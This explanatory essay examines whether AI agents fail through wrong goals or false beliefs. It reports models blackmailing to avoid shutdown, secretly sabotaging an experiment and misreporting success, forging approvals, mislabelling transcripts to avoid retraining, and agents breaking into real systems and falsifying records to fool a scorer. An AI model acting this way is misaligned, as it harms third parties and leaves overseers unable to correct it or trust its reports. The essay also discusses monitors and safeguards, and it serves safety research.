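Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, scoring 1 each time it succeeds, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of them. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores 0.99 on average. Real training never quite reaches the optimum, and training that stops within 0.01 of it may produce this mouse. If the cheese is later somewhere else in 90% of mazes, the mouse's average falls to 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is no larger than the tolerated shortfall (both are 0.01 here), some policy that pursues the wrong goal will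 pass.

Under the other method, the corner mouse can't pass, because its regret is 1 in every maze where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare those mazes are. By the paper's second theorem, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest worst-case regret will score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible after deployment on any mix of the same levels. Regret is a better target for the adversary than a low score, since an adversary looking for low scores could keep choosing mazes where even a perfect mouse does badly.

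In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random levels produced goal misgeneralisation. The regret-based methods produced less of it, and the more advanced ones did better than the simpler ones. But the regret-based methods did not always find the policies the theorem describes.

The second theorem limits the shortfall whatever its cause, since a mouse that plans badly also has high regret. Other researchers had promoted this kind of training as a way to improve agents' skills. The training also doesn't require developers to predict which wrong goal an agent might learn, which is usually the hard part. But they must be able to create levels that separate the goals and score those levels correctly. If no available level separates the goals, the adversary can't find one that exposes the wrong goal. If the scoring is wrong in those rare levels, the adversary may train the agent on the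 error.

### Teaching Claude the reasons

Nobody can generate every situation that a language model might meet, so a remedy's value depends on how far it generalises to new ones. Anthropic faced this problem after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in tests to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company tried.

They first looked for the cause. Ordinary safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no tasks in which the model used tools. They concluded that in the unfamiliar tests, Claude fell back on what it had learned from internet text and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. On this account, Claude failed partly because it had mistaken beliefs about what kind of situation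 it was in and how an AI behaves in such a situation.

Then they gave Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

| Extra training | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
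| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The last row is the surprising one, because in that training the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and the rate was 19% without that step.

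Training on close copies of the tests lowered the test score but didn't reduce misalignment in wider automated audits, so it mostly changed the behaviour tested. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of those audits. Kutasov and colleagues report the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on close copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on close copies.

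A follow-up casts further doubt on Sonnet 4.5's good result. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Its restraint seems to have depended at least partly on recognising the test, although suppressing those representations may have had other effects too.

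Another remedy targeted Claude's knowledge directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. In a separate experiment, the benefit persisted through further reinforcement learning.

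It is hard to say whether this changed the model's goal or its belief about the character it plays. Even Opus 4.5 still answers "what do you think?" somewhat differently from "what does Claude think?". A model could know Claude's values without fully adopting them, and its behaviour would then depart from those values in situations where it stops acting as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards, and they tested mainly Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models.

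### Clearer instructions

If a system misunderstood what people wanted, clearer instructions should be enough to fix the problem, and sometimes they are. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one particular tool and broke that instruction when the tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but it stopped once the instructions explained what to do if the tool didn't work.

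Lynch and colleagues tried clearer instructions on a failure that looks much more deliberate. They asked models to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an operator's instruction in each of 18 transcripts. Sonnet had refused on ethical grounds in all of them, for example when asked to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". But they also told the models in the prompt that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models out of such behaviour.

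Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said instead that the "compliant" label would be used against the behaviour it described, the rate fell to 16.7%. The question and transcripts were the same in both cases, so confusion about the question can't easily explain such a large change.

Next, they tightened the definition to state that a refusal is non-compliant even if the model had ethical reasons. With the original threat restored, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its replies contained no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one. The clearer definition left less room to justify a false label, but the model still usually didn't give the correct one. This is still an improvement, because an open refusal warns the people who rely on the labels. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, gave the correct label 92.2% of the time.

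Under the original definition, the judges also had an official way to abstain. Most of the Claude judges' replies were then abstentions, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%. The experiment used refusals that Claude models are especially likely to defend, so these figures don't show that Claude models are worse judges than other companies' models.

### Safeguards that cover both failures

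People who hold the outcome view can point to safeguards that work whether the goal or the capabilities failed, such as the recycle bin for deleted folders. Shah and colleagues recommend treating a model like an untrusted employee, with narrow permissions, isolated workspaces and records of everything it does. They also suggest training it to check with the user before any important action that can't be undone.

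Some researchers argue that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop accidents. If that is right, developers who can't diagnose a failure should defend against a wrong goal, which would also protect them from mistakes. An exception is harm that the system doesn't foresee. One example is an AI that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties. An overseer who knew everything the AI knew would still approve the design, so somebody has to test the compound.

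Defences built for mistakes protect less well against wrong goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a simple text filter that blocks destructive commands until the user approves them. The filter should be enough for a model that issues such a command by mistake, but a model that is deliberately causing damage will find another command.

Suppose such a filter catches each attempt 90% of the time. An agent that makes one mistaken attempt gets through 10% of the time. If an agent tries ten different commands, and the filter's chance of catching each is independent of the others, the probability that at least one gets through is

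$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Persistence matters more here than the type of failure. Agent A is almost certain that a backup exists, so if it also believed the filter was a software fault, it might keep trying too.

Simulations by Lynch and colleagues show how a model can work around a restriction. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, and the project lead restricted its right to post messages. But it could still write to a folder the training program read from. It put a file of zeros there so that the experiment had no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. In 20 runs of this scenario, it interfered secretly in 11 and openly in 8.

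In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was publishing a misleading safety result. The company's systems blocked the model's email to outside auditors and let it read, but not post in, a channel shared with other companies. So the model gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and drafted a question, which she posted in the channel. The restriction on the model's own messages worked as designed, but it did not cover a person acting on the model's behalf.

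Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until they found failures like these, so the results don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Twelve of Gemini's 20 runs also included a statement that it might be in a test. But the simulations still show that a permission has to cover the outcome as well as the usual route to it.

Human approval is an imperfect remedy for both failures. If Agent A tells the owner that a backup exists, and the owner relies on the same outdated log, the owner will approve the deletion. Approval corrects a false belief only if the person checks something that the agent didn't. An agent with a wrong goal may tamper with the approval itself, so a record of approvals is of little use if the agent can write to it. In a simulated cybersecurity job, Gemini 3.1 Pro deployed changes that nobody had authorised and forged a manager's name as the approver.

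Requiring the user's approval also does not prevent misuse by the user. In another simulation, a company founder asked for help hiding a payment to himself, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. An approval requirement would not have helped, because the founder committing the fraud would have been the one giving approval.

Broader training can help with both failures, as the random coins and the regret-based methods did. For Claude, adding descriptions of tools to safety conversations gave a small but significant improvement, even though the tasks never needed the tools. But the results of broader training are harder to check when the system may have learned to hide misbehaviour. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising the misbehaviour people catch also teaches a system which misbehaviour they miss. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep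 some detection methods out of training, so that they have an independent check afterwards. A mistaken system is easier to check, because an agent that misreads old backup logs has no reason to read them correctly only during a test.

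## What the incidents of 2026 show

Between April and July 2026, agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic mostly blamed a false belief for its agents' actions. OpenAI called its agents' actions misaligned, but a false belief played a large part there too.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model got into a real organisation's systems. Four of those six runs hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

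Every run was a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to the prompt, this was a simulation and Claude had no internet access. In fact, Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

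In Claude Opus 4.7's exercise, the made-up target company shared its name with a real website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, and got as far as a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but this never led it to stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, expecting the made-up company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to go further. Early on, it had reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation after all. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities for its connections, which were genuine, and it took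 the systems' date, 2026, as proof that they were staged.

The last model, built for internal research, couldn't reach its target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic wrote that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models did the tasks they were given in testing, mostly while mistaken about their surroundings. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it granted that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp.

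This reading fits the research model best. Like Agent A with the backup, the model acted on a false belief and changed course when it learned the truth, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner.

Opus 4.7 fits much less well. Anthropic says that where a model recognised a real system and kept going, it assumed that the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic mentions this assumption in its account of only two of the four runs. In the other two, it reports that the model knew the system was real and continued, and it mentions no belief that would excuse this. Even in the first two, the model recognised that the company was real and wrongly inferred that it had permission to attack it, which is an odd thing to infer from a prompt about a simulation.

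A model with "no goal of its own" beyond its assigned task can also have a wrong goal. Agent B's owner asked it to free disk space, and it deleted the folder, giving too little weight to what the owner would lose. A model that pursues only the flag and gives little or no weight to damage to strangers has a wrong goal in the same sense.

The comparison between the three models is suggestive at most, because they faced different exercises and clues, and the research model may have seen the clearest evidence. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident.

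Another case counts against the simplest version of the false-belief account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain what happened. The model might still have misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

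Anthropic also changed its language. In its later alignment assessment, it wrote of "misalignment of this severity", which is hard to reconcile with a mainly operational failure.

### A belief that suits the task

Mythos 5 is the hardest of the three to classify because it reached the right conclusion, then reasoned its way to a false one that allowed it to continue.

The model may have made an honest mistake. The prompt had said there was no internet access, and such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a target that looks real is weak evidence that it is real. A model whose training data end before 2026 could also find a 2026 date suspicious. Anyone who starts out nearly certain of something will reasonably discount a fair amount of evidence against it.

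But how certain would Mythos 5 have had to be? Suppose that capturing the flag is worth 1, attacking a real company is worth $-L$, and the model gives a probability $p$ to the target being real. Going on is better than stopping only if

$$(1-p) - pL > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad L < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

To go ahead at $p = 0.1$, the model would have to count the attack as less than 9 times as bad as the flag is good. At $p = 0.01$, the limit is 99. So a model that cares a lot about strangers' computers can go ahead only if it is almost sure that they aren't real, and this one had just noticed that they might be. Anthropic seems to accept something like this. It says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. For example, the model tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed for an email address, which it needed for an account at the registry.

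There are also signs that the task influenced the model's belief that it was in a simulation. Both of its bad arguments supported continuing. Once it had settled on this belief, it never reconsidered, and when automatic scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

A goal can produce a false belief without biasing any single step of the reasoning. Suppose that each time a model considers the question, it answers "real" with a probability of 0.8 and "simulated" with a probability of 0.2, independently of its previous answers. If it thinks again whenever the answer is "real", and gets on with the task as soon as the answer is "simulated", then within five attempts it will have settled on "simulated" with a probability of

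$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

The model is right four times out of five when it thinks about the question, but only one time in three when it acts. The fault is in its rule for when to stop thinking. It is unknown whether Mythos 5 worked like this, but a similar process would make its belief both sincere and motivated.

How to repair the model depends more on whether the reward, as well as the evidence, influences its belief than on whether the belief is sincere. Developers could test this by keeping the clues the same and changing what the model gains from each answer, for example by adding a solution inside the permitted network. If the model then recognises that the internet is real, its earlier error came at least partly from its motives, and better clues alone would be a poor remedy. If it makes the same mistake with nothing to gain, it probably does misread certificates and dates.

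In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote that it had asked the company to rule out exactly this possibility, that a model had reasoned past its own correct conclusion, with evidence from outside the transcripts. The demand is fair because a transcript records the argument that the model accepted, and a rationalisation can look the same there as an honest error.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted and what they knew

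The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed it from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack between 11 and 13 July. Most ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

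The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to obtain a flag by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag. In its technical report, OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. On average, a task from that group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

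Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. They didn't think this would be enough, because they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had got the flag. Much of what they did next was meant to fool that scorer, and they hoped that data on Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

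Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, and 89 were also looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had an AI system classify each agent's main motive for joining. It was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, but the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

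In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. They found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another admitted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings are evidence against an early account by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents may not have considered their work cheating.

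A few agents refused to take part. Others would not email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, because that would be social engineering, even though they were using a hacked system at the time. These agents could evidently recognise and apply a limit, but they did so very selectively. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

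OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals as four patterns behind this. It traces some of them to training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, briefly wondered whether that was allowed, copied it and received a high reward. Complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This is better evidence of a learned goal than the attack alone, but it doesn't show how much of the attack came from that run.

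Some agents gave up their remaining chance of passing to let others learn something about the scorer, so the wrong goal wasn't simply each agent's own score. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work together generalised to settings where they should have worked alone.

Convenient beliefs also appear here. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second was a fellow test-taker with no authority to give it. Like Mythos 5, the first agent had the right answer and dropped it for a poor reason that let it continue.

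This account relies heavily on what the agents wrote, because OpenAI had locked away the research model and the investigators couldn't rerun the incident with it. The investigators also left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so their conclusions may be too charitable to the agents. They also couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

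### Hiding from a check that did not exist

OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that read transcripts. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag that it already had.

Not knowing this, the agents put great effort into covering their tracks. At least 20% of those in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. At least 96 falsified the record of some of their own actions, all in small trials as far as the investigators could see. The agents nearly always said they aimed to deceive the automatic scorer, and rarely wrote about deceiving people. OpenAI calls the episode a "failed metagame" because reasoning about how the test worked led agents to keep attacking Hugging Face without improving their scores.

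In an essay on the incident, LaNeave argues that the concealment began with a false belief about the evaluator. She writes that the agents may not have needed a goal that conflicted with the evaluator's, because an agent that wrongly expects punishment for admitting a mistake has a reason to hide it even if the evaluator would prefer honesty.

That explains why the agents hid their cheating, but not why they wanted credit for it. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and they would fail if they used anything else. They were wrong about how OpenAI would enforce the rule, but they knew the rule, and an agent that wanted to follow it would have had nothing to hide.

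The table separates the two faults. It simplifies a good deal, because it leaves out the agents' other motives.

| | Believes that the scorer reads transcripts | Knows that the scorer checks only the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to solve the task as instructed | Tries the intended flaw and reports failure | Does the same |
| Wants a pass by any means | Hides its tracks and attacks Hugging Face for clues | Submits the flag it worked out and stops |

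On this account, the attack needed both the wrong aim and the false belief. Correcting the belief might have spared Hugging Face, but it would have left OpenAI with agents that cheated quietly and test results that greatly overstated their skill. Correcting the aim would have removed the reason for the attack, whether or not the belief was false. The false belief made the damage worse but also made the wrong aim much easier to see.

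The real agents' failures were harder to classify. Agents looking for solutions or for better access might have attacked Hugging Face anyway, and OpenAI's agents had been breaking out of their test environments since May.

LaNeave proposes a useful experiment in which researchers tell agents exactly what the evaluator can see, what it penalises and what happens if they admit a mistake. If the agents go on inventing threats at about the same rate, concealment is probably a habit or a default strategy. If they mostly stop, their beliefs about the evaluator were part of the cause. But an agent that wants to pass by any means would also stop hiding once it had nothing to gain, so the experiment can't show that the agent's aim was sound.

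### What the companies changed

The two companies started from different diagnoses but ended up with similar lists of measures. Some of the measures make sense only if a particular diagnosis is right.

| Measure | Company | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Better isolation of test environments | Both | The harm alone |
| More monitoring of what agents do during tests | Both | The harm alone |
| Prompts that state which systems are in scope | Anthropic (suggested in July) | A false belief |
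| Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | OpenAI | A wrong goal |
| Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | OpenAI | A wrong goal, or a false belief about who is in charge |
| Removal of training tasks that encourage misbehaviour | Anthropic | A wrong goal |

Even without knowing why the agents had broken in, anyone could see that a test of hacking skills should not have an open route to the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule rightly puts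 the burden of proof on those who want to continue, since a diagnosis usually takes much longer than half an hour.

OpenAI could have used such a rule earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. OpenAI says that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, that responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, and that on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Whatever their reasons, the agents were already somewhere they should not have been.

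Monitoring is useful whether an agent fails through its goal or through its capabilities, but the monitor's design depends on which kind of failure it has to catch. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Those agents wrote openly about cheating. Mythos 5 wrote that everything around it was simulated, so a monitor that flagged only admissions of wrongdoing might have missed it. The monitor would also have to check which systems the agent was acting on.

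Clearer prompts can correct a false belief, but instructions can apparently also restrain an agent that isn't confused. Anthropic thinks that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had spelled out which systems were in scope. OpenAI's agents already knew that Hugging Face was out of scope, yet in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the tendency to compromise outside systems, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. This is a reason not to infer that an agent was confused just because an instruction worked.

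The training measures depend most on the diagnosis. If Claude had only been misinformed, teaching it to stop would address a fault it didn't have. But Opus 4.7 and the research model both looked for other targets when they couldn't reach the intended one, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did with their impossible tasks. Anthropic has since added a test with a misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution, which suggests that it no longer attributes the incidents to a wrong sentence in a prompt.

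OpenAI also stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The harm alone could justify a pause while engineers secured the systems, but deciding what to change before training resumed required some idea of what had gone wrong.

According to The Decoder, METR has called for outside investigators to examine that view too, by checking whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned measures would reliably address the causes. METR's own work with Redwood on the Hugging Face attack covered neither question. In Anthropic's case, a review by METR was still only planned at the end of August.
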